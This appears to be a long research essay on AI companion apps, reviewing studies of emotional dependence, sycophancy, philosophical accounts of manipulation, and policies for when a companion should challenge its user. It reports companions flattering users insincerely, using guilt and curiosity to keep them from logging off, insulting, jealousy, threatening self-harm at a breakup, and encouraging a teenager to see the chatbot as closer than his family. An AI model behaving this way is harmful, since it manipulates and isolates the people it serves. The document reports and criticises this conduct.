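Three weeks of assigned conversations are a poor substitute for months of using a companion by choice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that people drift into this kind of use. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets a kind answer. Each good experience makes them more likely to turn to the AI again, while friends, who are sometimes asleep or in a bad mood, start to seem like more trouble.

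Their main evidence is an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise was 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who stuck to impersonal topics.

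Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, talking about personal matters probably caused the shift. But they asked people whom they would prefer to talk to, rather than recording whom they actually called. They also didn't vary how much the model agreed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of having a patient listener at any hour.

Guingrich and Graziano's own trial found less to worry about. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one week and after two, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the game players did, but not at the end of the trial.

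Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. By that measure, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 40 (62%) had kept playing the word games for at least a while, and 14 (22%) had gone back to Replika.

This is good evidence that a few weeks with a companion doesn't make most people dependent on it. It is much weaker evidence about Ruth, who chose her companion and has kept it for eight months. The Replika group had 78 people, so the trial could also have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

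For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users, who had chosen their own companions, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, and were more likely than others to use it for company and tell it personal things. In the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

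The links were small. Heavy use at the start was linked to well-being a year later only indirectly, because early heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Through that route, someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would score only about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being.

A panel study like this can show which things tend to occur together, and partly in what order, but not what causes what. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the companion may not have displaced anyone. A user whose closest friends moved away would see fewer people, feel worse and probably chat more with the companion. Nearly two thirds of the original users were also missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that. The surveys didn't measure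 whether the companions agreed with their users or challenged them.

### What users say it has done to them

Interviews are better at showing how agreement might change someone's relationships. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Twelve of them also kept a diary of important moments in the relationship.

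Many participants valued constant validation, and several thought it had done them good. One woman said her companion had taught her to notice when she was angry and to pause before acting on it. But she found it harder to comfort other people after so long in a relationship where only she received comfort. Another participant had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called the biggest victim of her AI relationship, though she didn't think this was a big problem.

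Some users found it hard to leave their companions. Seven of the 16 had broken up with them, and five of those seven had gone back. One user compared the relationship to taking drugs, because she struggled to get used to life without it for even a few days.

A person could be dependent on a companion for a time and better off later. One student spent a summer texting her companion every night until she fell asleep, and gave up video games and calls with her friends. She then started college and credited the companion's pep talks with helping her make many good friends there. A survey would have counted her as a case of displacement in July but might have counted her as a success by October.

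Companions can also validate someone at another person's expense. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that make it difficult for users to leave, describes a woman whose parents didn't support her going to a concert. Her companion told her that they might not understand how precious such emotional fulfilment was to her. The remark was kind and may have been true, but a year of similar remarks would steadily lower her opinion of her parents. Ruth's companion could do the same by telling her that her husband doesn't understand her dream.

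Interviews can't show how common any of this is. People who agree to discuss an AI romance for an hour are unusual, and none of them can know what they would have been like without it.

### Does challenge protect people or draw them in?

The argument that challenge protects people is that it makes a companion less gratifying to talk to, so the companion should compete less with their friends. Among Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, attraction to the sycophantic AI was associated with feeling understood by it, and people felt less understood by the challenging one. Challenge might also protect Ruth's judgement, if she gets used to hearing objections and starts to raise them herself.

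But most of that protection might come from removing the flattery, since the neutral AI was also less attractive than the sycophantic one. If a companion stopped calling the restaurant a wonderful idea, Ruth might be just as likely to consult her sister as if it had argued with her.

Challenge could plausibly deepen dependency too. Friends sometimes disagree, so a companion that never does is easier to dismiss as a toy. In Sun and Wang's experiment, a complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it didn't change its position to please people. If Ruth's companion talks her out of one bad investment, she will have a good reason to trust it and may start consulting it about every purchase. She could come to depend on its judgement, and not just on its company as she might if it always agreed with her.

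One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she loved it, and for three or four days it gently turned her down, saying she should love someone in the real world. She told it that this was hurting her and kept trying until it agreed to be with her. Looking back, she thought it might have noticed her pain and relented. The refusals were meant to prevent an attachment, but because the companion gave in, they became part of the romance. A challenge that the companion abandons under pressure may be worse than none, since it lets the user feel that she has won over someone with a mind of their own.

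The content of the challenge probably matters too. Suppose Ruth's companion doubts her budget. It could offer to go through the figures with her every evening that week, or it could ask whether her husband has seen them. Both responses question the budget, but the first means more time with the companion and the second encourages her to talk to someone else.

None of these studies tested whether people could still make good decisions without their AI, so the worry about judgement remains a guess. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied by degrees how much a model sought or avoided a relationship with people over 20 daily sessions, and separately varied whether it was personalised. Researchers could vary a companion's readiness to challenge in the same way over several months, with its memory left on, then take it away for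 a week, give people a difficult decision and see whom they asked.

### Users who are isolated or unwell

The evidence is mixed on whether lonely or troubled people are the most affected. In the Replika trial, the 31 people who scored as vulnerable on measures such as loneliness and mental health reported no greater effects on their relationships than the others did. The effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found were no stronger in people with weaker social ties.

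*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile emotional states during and after use. Mildly distressed users tended to feel better on the day they used a companion and worse afterwards. The companion may have caused the later decline, or it may have briefly relieved distress that would have continued anyway.

An experiment with 31 vulnerable people would probably miss a rare but serious harm. Shi and colleagues recount the Senate testimony of the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told Adam that his brother knew only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. It was encouraging a boy in serious trouble to see it as closer to him than his family, though one case can't show how often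 this happens or how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

There is a good argument for challenging a user in that position earlier. If Ruth's companion says nothing about the restaurant, her husband, her sister or her bank may still object. A user with nobody else to talk to has no such protection, so a mistaken silence is more serious and the companion should speak on weaker grounds. The reason is the user's isolation, which could be just as complete on the first day of use. Long use matters because it can reveal the isolation, for instance when someone who used to mention colleagues every week hasn't mentioned anybody since June. Long use may also have helped cause the isolation.

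A companion can object earlier and still be gentle. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with flat, machine-like ones and found no significant difference in whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Gentle wording therefore needn't weaken an objection, at least for ordinary participants reading about imagined quarrels. But a gentle objection can still hurt, as it did for the woman whose companion turned her down. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt really bad whenever his companion reminded him that it was an AI.

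Some users accept correction along with comfort. One woman with depression and anxiety, who had been with her companion for over a year, said it gave her somewhere she didn't have to pretend to be well. It also nudged her to do the right thing, she said, and she now took her medication much more reliably. Another participant stopped taking his medication and left therapy after his companion helped him manage his stress. He felt much better and may have been right to stop, but a companion should have asked whether he had talked to his doctor, however long it had known him.

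People also sometimes mainly need comfort. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* mentions a woman going through a divorce who found ChatGPT helpful even though it flattered her and never challenged her. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants messaged her companion while crying on the floor before an exam, and it calmed her down. Any criticism of how she had revised could wait until after the exam.

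## Manipulation: when accumulated trust is used to influence

A companion that holds back its criticism until after an exam is choosing the moment when the student will take it best, and few people would object. But a company could apply the same idea to a whole relationship. Suppose it finds that users take objections better from a companion that has supported them for a while, so it instructs the model to agree with new users about nearly everything in their first month and to start objecting in their sixth. In the first month, the companion tells Ruth that her CV is excellent and that she was right to walk out of a family lunch. It would have said both regardless of the CV's quality or who had started the argument. In the sixth month, it objects to the restaurant, with good reasons, and she listens.

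Ruth may well be better off as a result. Whether the company has manipulated her depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What counts as manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision in a way that the person isn't, and couldn't easily become, aware of. In one of their examples, you plan to spend an evening drinking martinis, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them. You decide not to drink. Your friends have manipulated you, even though you did what you thought best, because you didn't know they were steering you. If other friends had openly tempted you with martinis, you would have known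 what they were doing, and giving in would have been your own decision.

By this definition, the company has probably manipulated Ruth. She knows the companion is trying to talk her out of the restaurant, but not that it agreed with her in the first month to make this easier. Susser and colleagues, however, think manipulation has to succeed. If Ruth would have dropped the plan after hearing the same reasons from anyone, the early agreement made no difference and the company only tried to manipulate her. They also worry more about hidden influence when it targets a particular person's weaknesses, and a companion with months of notes about Ruth could easily target hers.

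Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If bypassing reason means doing what people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything counts as manipulation, since even a person being guilt-tripped can still deliberate. If it means any non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation.

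The companion's objection falls in between. It gives Ruth reasons to consider, but her fondness for the companion may lead her to give them more weight. Massimo Renzo's version of the idea fits her case better. He thinks a manipulator uses a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Ruth might reason that the companion recognised when she was right, so it is probably correct now that it says she is wrong. That is a sensible inference from the companion's past agreement, but the company has tampered with that evidence.

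Robert Noggle defined manipulation in 1996 as an attempt to make someone believe something false, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or pay attention to something other than what matters most. If Ruth's CV was mediocre, the companion manipulated her in the first month by giving her a false belief about it. Its later objection gives her true beliefs and a justified worry, so it isn't manipulative in itself, though she may take it seriously partly because she overestimates the companion's judgement.

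Noggle's followers disagree about whether the state of mind a manipulator tries to induce must actually be faulty, or whether the manipulator only has to believe it is. The first view is easier to apply to software because it doesn't require establishing what the model believes.

These definitions don't easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which usually hide nothing and may not create false beliefs. Some philosophers therefore count certain kinds of pressure as manipulation too. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Similarly, Ruth could give up the restaurant to avoid disappointing her companion. To cover both deception and pressure, manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it.

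A company may also never have planned any of this. If it trains a model on what keeps people subscribed, the model could learn to flatter new users because flattery works. Susser and colleagues require intent, so they wouldn't call the result manipulation. Michael Klenk would, because he counts it as manipulation to influence people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. His view seems better suited to companions, since a company could avoid a charge that requires intent by not looking into why its training worked.

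### Saving up agreement

The social psychologist Edward E. Jones studied how people make themselves liked in order to get something. In *Ingratiation* (1964), he described the main tactics as paying compliments, agreeing with the other person's opinions, doing favours and presenting oneself attractively. These are all ordinary behaviour, but Jones called ingratiation illicit because it depends on the other person taking the compliment or agreement at face value.

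This is the basis of a strong argument against deliberately saving up credit. Ruth took the companion's praise of her CV as an assessment, but the companion would have praised a bad CV too. Her trust in its judgement therefore rests partly on a false belief, which the company gave her so that it could use her trust later. Even if everything the companion says about the restaurant is true, she listens partly because the company deceived her.

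The schedule also has to stay secret. Hollander thought a leader must seem sincere, and a companion that follows the schedule can seem sincere only until its users find out about it.

Jones noticed that the more someone depends on another person's goodwill, the more they stand to gain from flattery, and the more reason the other person has to suspect it. A clerk who wants a promotion risks looking insincere by laughing at all of the manager's jokes. A company that depends on subscriptions should face the same suspicion, and half of Volpato and colleagues' participants did worry that their AI told them what they wanted to hear. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described flattering models as honest or objective, so suspicion may restrain AI companions less than it restrains clerks.

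The argument is only against agreeing with Ruth insincerely so that she will listen to the companion later. If the companion praised the CV because it was good, and its advice about the landlord was sound, her trust rests on a real record and she has reason to listen.

Researchers could check whether a language model's praise is sincere without deciding whether models have beliefs. If a model told to build goodwill calls a CV excellent, they could remove that instruction, present the same CV and see whether the model still calls it excellent.

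### How this differs from tact

Friends and therapists also choose when to say difficult things. A friend wouldn't tell Ruth on the day of her father's funeral that her eulogy was too long. A therapist may spend several sessions getting to know a client before bringing up his drinking. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks this general kind of influence is often manipulation, and that there is usually nothing wrong with it. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, and he calls manipulation a "social lubricant". If he is right, the company could admit that its policy is manipulative and still defend it.

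The therapist and the company differ most clearly in sincerity. The companion told Ruth that her CV was excellent, whereas a therapist who waits until the fifth session to discuss a client's drinking hasn't told him in the first that he drinks sensibly. The difference is less clear when someone only keeps quiet, because silence can mislead too. If the client asks in the first session whether he drinks too much and the therapist changes the subject, the client may reasonably conclude that he doesn't.

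Waiting can also be a failure to help. If Ruth is going to transfer her savings on Friday, a companion that hasn't finished building rapport should still speak up on Thursday. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in trying to influence people. Her example of the opposite extreme is a person who lets a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop them.

It also matters whose aims the influence serves. A friend who picks a quiet evening to talk about the restaurant is helping Ruth keep her savings, which she presumably wants too. A company may want the same for her, but a month of flattery helps it keep a subscriber whether or not a useful objection ever follows. But serving someone's aims isn't enough to justify the method. The friends who posted articles about calories were helping the drinker do what he had already decided was best. Renzo says that in such cases the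 manipulator still imposes an end on the other person, because he doesn't leave them free to choose whether and how to pursue their own goal.

A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew how it was done. If Ruth's friend told her, "I waited until you'd had some sleep," Ruth would probably thank her. But she would have to reconsider the CV, the family lunch and perhaps the restaurant if the companion told her that it had praised everything in the first month so that she would listen in the sixth.

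On Susser and colleagues' account, disclosure matters because people who know about an influence can consider it when they decide. Smokers, for instance, can easily guess why cigarette packets carry frightening pictures. But suppose the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there so that smokers would take up drinking instead. Smokers who found out would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures would be the same.

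A fair test is whether Ruth would have signed up on the first day for a companion that planned to flatter her for a month so that she would take its criticism later. A sentence on page nine of the terms of service wouldn't inform her in practice, and asking her in the sixth month would be unfair because she may be too attached to the companion to mind. Some people might sign up, just as people hire a personal trainer and expect encouragement they haven't earned. They would then know to discount the praise, so it would presumably build less trust.

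Disclosure also exposes deception better than it exposes pressure. A companion that openly begs Ruth not to log off is hiding nothing, but it may still be exploiting her affection.

### When credit protects bad behaviour

Trust can also lead people to excuse behaviour they would condemn in someone else. Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino (2013), in *A Double Standard when Group Members Behave Badly*, asked 86 students to imagine a close match between the football team they supported and its main rival. In the story, either a captain or an ordinary player argued furiously with the referee and behaved offensively towards the other side. The students rated on a seven-point scale how friendly, likeable, warm and approachable he was.

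| Who lost his temper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Captain of the student's own team | 4.24 |
| Player on the student's own team | 3.00 |
| Captain of the rival team | 2.61 |
| Player on the rival team | 2.33 |

An experiment about netball had similar results, and not because people expect captains to behave like this. In a preliminary survey, students rated how far such a captain was "just doing his duty" at 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5.

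The researchers call this leniency transgression credit and distinguish it from Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit because a leader can have transgression credit without earning it. They found the same double standard in an online experiment where the leader was a stranger, supposedly chosen at random, who copied the answer to a puzzle from the internet. In another experiment, though, people were lenient only if they thought the leader was acting in the group's interest. In *A step too far?* (2014), Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues report that racism by a leader also inhibits the effect.

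Ruth's companion isn't a captain, so these experiments apply to it only loosely. A study by Shapiro and colleagues, which the football paper cites, is closer to her situation. They asked management students to think of a leader in their organisation who had let them down. Students who described a more mutually supportive relationship with the leader were less inclined to punish the misbehaviour. We would expect this if past support makes people more forgiving, but the students chose their own examples, and those who remained on good terms with a leader may have recalled a smaller offence.

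*Teflon leadership* (Metz and Kövesdi, 2026) discusses politicians who keep their legitimacy and public support despite repeatedly breaking moral and political norms. The paper combines earlier research into a conceptual framework and doesn't test whether credit causes the leniency. It adds the idea that breaking norms can help a populist leader by making them seem authentic and strengthening their followers' loyalty. Similarly, a user who has heard that AI systems flatter people might take a companion's insult as a sign that it is honest.

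### Would a trusting user check its advice?

Some of this influence is a proper use of trust. If the companion has corrected Ruth on nine points of law and been right each time, she has good reason to accept the tenth correction without looking it up. Not checking would be a mistake if her trust came from flattery or from the companion's help with a quite different subject.

There is very little evidence about how closely trusting users examine a companion's advice. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was very smart, not weak, because it protected her from getting hurt. This reassurance was questionable, but she said that she trusted the companion more after such replies and asked for its judgement more often. This is only one person's account, and the interview can't show how carefully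 she considered the advice that followed.

Researchers could test whether the way a companion earns trust affects how often users check its advice. The companion would earn some users' trust through accurate help and others' through flattery, then give everyone the same plausible but mistaken advice. If both groups checked it equally rarely, a companion's later criticism would be risky, as would its praise. Ruth, for example, might drop a sound investment because a companion she trusted had misread the lease.

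### Insults, jealousy and blocked messages

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* also describes companions that used a romantic relationship against their users.

One woman's companion seemed like a gentleman at first. Later it told her that she looked like an idiot and that she was overreacting. When she said she was putting on a dress for a party, it told her to change because the dress didn't look good and would attract attention. When she eventually tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the companion on a character with a mental illness from a book, which the woman hadn't read. That explains much of its behaviour, though the platform still let it threaten her.

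Other companions caused trouble without such an obvious explanation. One repeatedly accused a user of infidelity because, in a scene they were acting out, a male student sat next to her in a lecture. Another showed jealousy of a woman's real boyfriend, and she started calling him her "boy best friend" to placate it. When she went to his city, it sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and telling her that it could be better.

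A third companion got angry during arguments and blocked its user, who then had to win it back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. The company profited from her attempts to make up, though that doesn't prove it designed the arguments to make money.

Interviews like these show that a companion can criticise someone against their wishes without helping them, but they can't show how often this happens.

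### Saying goodbye

Researchers have better figures on how companions respond when people try to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers classified the app's reply.

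In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. In some, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or said it needed them. In others, it hinted at something worth staying for or acted out grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics, so it is possible to make a friendly companion without them.

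The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with an AI for 15 minutes, send a farewell and receive one of six replies. After a friendly goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it role-played grabbing them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

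Curiosity kept people chatting after the promise of one more thing, and anger led people to send more messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In a sample of 250 conversations where people wrote back, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself. The experiment may overstate or understate the effect on real users because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, and some may not have particularly wanted to go.

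None of this required months of trust. The audit used new conversations, and a later experiment found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. That tactic relies on curiosity, which even a stranger can arouse. A plea such as "I need you" might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for eight months. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that long or intimate relationships could strengthen tactics based on guilt, but they didn't study such relationships.

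### Telling challenge from control

Telling a woman to change her dress before a party is a challenge because she hadn't asked and didn't want to hear it. Telling Ruth to read the lease before she signs is also a challenge. The first is controlling and the second useful mostly because of what gives each remark its influence and what happens if the user ignores it.

Suppose Ruth's companion opposes the restaurant by writing, "Ask to see the lease, because you'd be liable for the rent if it closed." That objection depends on the lease, which she can check or show to someone else. Now suppose it writes, "After everything we've been through, I can't believe you'd do this." This message makes no claim about the restaurant that she could check. If she gives up the plan, she may be doing so to keep her evening conversations, much as Faden's patient took the drug to keep his doctor happy.

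A companion can make someone feel bad without manipulating them. If it reminds Ruth that half the money is her husband's, she may feel guilty, and by Noggle's standard that guilt suits the situation. Guilt about logging off at midnight doesn't, because she hasn't wronged the companion by going to bed.

Ruth should also be able to reject a challenge without being punished. If she reads the lease and decides to invest anyway, the companion should be as patient and easy to reach that evening as it was the day before. It may still decline to write a false message to her husband, but it should be no firmer than it would have been if she had taken its advice about the restaurant. A company could check this by comparing how its companion treats people after they follow its advice and after they ignore it.

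A reply's tone is a poor guide to how strongly it influences people. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, 1,137 people each read one reply and judged the app that sent it. They thought all five tactics were more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, and the needy and restraining replies made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others. The polite promise of one more thing did not have this effect, although it had kept people talking the longest.

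## Whether and how readiness to challenge should change over time

Even if a companion never flatters Ruth or punishes her for disagreeing, its designers have to decide how strong its grounds must be before it objects to one of her plans, and whether that standard should change as the months pass.

### When speaking up is worth it

A simple rule shows what the decision depends on. The companion should speak if

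p × a × L > c

Here p is the chance that Ruth is mistaken, and a is the chance that she heeds the challenge. L is the loss she avoids by heeding it, and c is the cost of speaking, such as annoying her or spoiling her evening. Both L and c are in pounds so that they can be compared. The numbers in the table are made up, and c is 50 throughout.

| | p | a | L | p × a × L | Speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
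| Month 1, small investment | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | No |
| Month 8, small investment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 150 | Yes |
| Month 1, large investment | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 300 | Yes |
| Month 8, large investment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 1,500 | Yes |

The smallest loss worth mentioning is 50 divided by p × a, or about 1,667 in month 1 and 333 in month 8. The eight months change the decision only for losses between those two figures. Below 333 the companion should keep quiet in both months, and above 1,667 it should speak up even in month 1. Its history with Ruth therefore hardly matters if she is about to put in all her savings.

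Between the months, the companion learned about the café, which raised p, and Ruth came to trust the companion, which raised a. Only the rise in a affects the companion's readiness to challenge. With 1,000 at stake, it needs p above 50% when a is 0.1, but only above 17% when a is 0.3. If a had stayed at 0.1, the better information would have brought the total to 50, which isn't enough because it must exceed 50.

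Under this rule, the case for a companion becoming readier to challenge its user depends largely on whether people heed a companion more over time. Nobody has shown that they do, and in the three-week experiment with an AI that challenged people, they showed little sign of coming to like it more.

The rule also leaves out the harm of talking Ruth out of a good plan. If G is what she would have gained from it, the companion should speak only if

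a × (p × L − (1 − p) × G) > c

Suppose Ruth has 10,000 at stake in month 1 and would gain 4,000 if the restaurant did well. The left side is then 0.1 × (3,000 − 2,800), or 20, and the companion should keep quiet, although it should have spoken under the simpler rule. Trust multiplies the harm of a mistaken objection as well as the benefit of a sound one. The extra term matters less if the companion asks whether Ruth has read the lease than if it tells her to drop the plan, because she can read the lease, find nothing wrong and go ahead.

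### Stubborn users and flattering models

The rule works badly for people who don't take advice. If Ruth never listens to anyone about money, a might be 0.004. Even with 10,000 at stake and an even chance that she is wrong, the simple rule gives only 20, so the companion may say nothing. It would give the fewest warnings to people who ignore them, and it could justify any silence by predicting that nobody would listen. Models already give way most to users who seem closed to disagreement.

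One answer is that a is easy to underestimate, because the companion sees Ruth dismiss an objection but not whether she thinks about it later. Designers could also set a minimum for a when the loss would be serious. With a minimum of 0.1, the total for the stubborn Ruth rises from 20 to 500.

But even an accurate estimate of a wouldn't always justify silence. A doctor tells a smoker about the risks even after several other doctors have failed to persuade him, partly because he is entitled to know what he is choosing. Ruth is likewise entitled to know that shareholders get repaid last, whatever she does about it. And if she asks the companion to write the false message to her husband, it can refuse whether or not she agrees with its reasons.

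The term c should include only the downsides of speaking for Ruth and for other people affected by her decision. If a company also counted the risk of a cancelled subscription, the calculation would seem to justify saying nothing.

A sycophantic model underestimates p, which is a different problem. Suppose Ruth's profile leads the model to estimate a 10% chance that she is mistaken when the evidence supports 50%. For the small investment, the month 8 total then falls from 150 to 30, the same as in month 1, so the companion still says nothing even though it has more information and more of her trust. In the Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, sycophancy was notably more common on relationships and spirituality, which suggests that this error varies a good deal by subject.

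Letting a model do the calculation by itself during a conversation would therefore be unwise. The rule is more useful to designers, who can choose a threshold in advance and test the model's estimates by giving it the facts without the user's opinions.

### Five policies

The table shows how five policies might treat a plan with the same amount at stake in each month. The percentages, again invented, are the chance of serious loss at which the companion speaks up.

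| Policy | Month 1 | Month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant readiness | 50% | 50% |
| Rising with the relationship | 50% | 20% |
| Challenging early | 20% | 50% |
| Set by the user | Ruth's choice | Ruth's latest choice |
| Constant readiness, changing manner | 50%, in neutral words | 50%, in words that suit Ruth |

**Constant readiness** doesn't depend on any theory of goodwill. The companion can still object more often in month 8, because by then it knows about the café. Ruth also knows what its silence means, because that meaning doesn't change between January and August.

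A companion that keeps its readiness to challenge constant makes no use of the trust it has really earned. Even if Ruth would now welcome a question about a plan with a 30% chance of failing, the companion won't ask it. People who expect a good friend to mention small doubts will find this policy rather cold. Keeping readiness constant also takes work, because most models researchers have tested drift towards agreement as they learn about a user.

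**Letting readiness rise** is easiest to justify for those middling losses. A new assistant that questioned every 500-pound purchase Ruth made would be a nuisance, but after eight months it might be able to predict which ones she would regret, and she might be glad if it questioned those.

A companion can't easily tell why Ruth listens. She may listen because its advice has been good, or because she can't face an evening without it. Either reason raises a, so a companion following the rule would press hardest on the people who depend on it most. The policy also passes the disclosure test only if the companion was honest in the early months and Ruth knew that it would become more willing to challenge her.

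A better version would tie the companion's readiness to challenge to its record on a particular subject. If it has corrected Ruth on tenancy law several times and been right, she has good reason to hear its weaker doubts about the lease. That record might take two weeks or two years to build, and it wouldn't entitle the companion to comment on her marriage.

**Challenging early** means the companion speaks up readily in the first weeks, while Ruth is still working out what it is for. If it tells her on the second day that her letter threatens the landlord with something the law doesn't allow, she learns that it will point out mistakes. A later objection to the restaurant is then consistent with how it has always behaved, and doesn't follow five months of encouragement.

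People can respond well to a critic from the start if they know its job is to criticize. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, 15 reviewed their own work, 15 followed written prompts about who might object to it, and 15 received objections that an AI agent wrote on virtual sticky notes in a deliberately adversarial tone.

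The students with the agent edited 1.93 of their ideas on average, compared with 0.53 among those who reviewed their work alone. They also rated the experience as fairly enjoyable, at 5.13 out of 7. One student said he had ignored the aggressive tone and focused on the information, though another felt that the agent had criticised every aspect of her design. The written prompts led to 1.60 edits, not significantly different from the agent's result, so much of the benefit may come from considering objections at all.

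This was a 90-minute exercise, and nobody's savings were at stake. It also avoids the policy's main weakness: a companion knows least about someone at the start. Its early objections may rest on thin evidence, and two or three wrong ones could teach Ruth to ignore it. Worse, a companion that looked for faults just to build a reputation for frankness would be as insincere as one that praised her CV to win her over. It could instead lead Ruth to expect frankness by telling her on the first day what it will speak up about, and then doing so when it has grounds.

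**Letting the user decide** arguably respects Ruth's choices most, and her invitation gives the companion standing to challenge her that its months of help don't provide. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* offers a related argument for having models follow instructions within a fixed order of authority. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

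Han and Martelaro's students had this kind of control. After the agent's first four objections, each student could put ideas into one of two on-screen frames, one for decisions they wanted to settle and one for areas where they wanted more pressure. Fourteen of the 15 used the frames, and 11 used them to spare existing ideas from further pushback. Some protected their plan to use a chatbot or AI because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks or that they could design around the problems. One protected the principle "prioritize efficiency".

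The researchers didn't test whether the protected ideas were worse than the others, so their results don't show that people protect their worst ideas. The students may have considered the objections and sensibly moved on. Still, the objection to user control is that Ruth is most likely to forbid a subject when she least wants to hear about it. If she had told the companion in July never to question the restaurant, it would have had to keep quiet about the shareholder agreement in August.

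The students in the experiment heard one round of objections before they could stop any, which suggests a compromise. Ruth's companion could state a serious objection once, let her close the subject, and return to it only if it learned something new, such as that she was putting in everything and not just half. A company would also have to choose the default carefully, since many people never open the settings.

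**Constant readiness with a changing manner** lets the companion use what it has learned about Ruth without needing less evidence to challenge her. In month 1 it might write, "Has your friend run a restaurant before?" In month 8 it might write, "You told me his café closed owing money to suppliers. Did he ever pay them?" Both questions are about his record, but Ruth will probably find the second harder to dismiss. The companion may also have learned whether she prefers plain figures to sympathy.

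The weak point of this policy is that wording and readiness aren't fully separate. A companion that adapts to Ruth's dislike of criticism might go from "You could lose all your savings" to "Just make sure you've thought it through!" A company counting challenges could record both, although Ruth would learn almost nothing from the second. A reasonable check is to show the message to someone else and ask what problem it points out. If they can't tell, the companion has in practice become less ready to challenge her.

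Speaking familiarly can also pressure the user. "I know how much you've been hoping for this" may be considerate, but "I thought you knew better by now" appeals to the relationship instead of giving a reason.

### Bringing up the café

Under any of these policies, the companion has to decide whether an objection should mention something Ruth told it months ago. Guo and colleagues turned their interviews into instructions for making that decision. The model has to check whether each memory is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits its use, and whether it would improve the answer. The model then checks why the memory should be used now and how much can be concluded from it.

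These checks are quite demanding in Ruth's case. The companion must check that the café belonged to this friend, whether he has since paid the suppliers, and whether Ruth has asked it not to bring the café up. If she has, Guo and colleagues' instructions also forbid hinting at it. The café is clearly relevant to the restaurant, and the moment is right because she is about to send the message. But one failed business doesn't show that the friend is dishonest, so the companion should ask about the debts without questioning his character.

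The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, state it, or first ask permission with a question that doesn't reveal it. For comfort and small favours, using the memory without mentioning it is often best. One interviewee was pleased when a role-play character put her hand into his pocket, as he had done before, without saying that he remembered.

A challenge is different because Ruth needs to know the reasons for it. If the companion doubts the plan because of the café but talks only about how risky restaurants are in general, she won't know to tell it that the friend repaid everyone last year. Leaving out the café might be tactful, but it would hide the reason she could most easily correct. So the companion should usually mention the café unless she has closed the subject.

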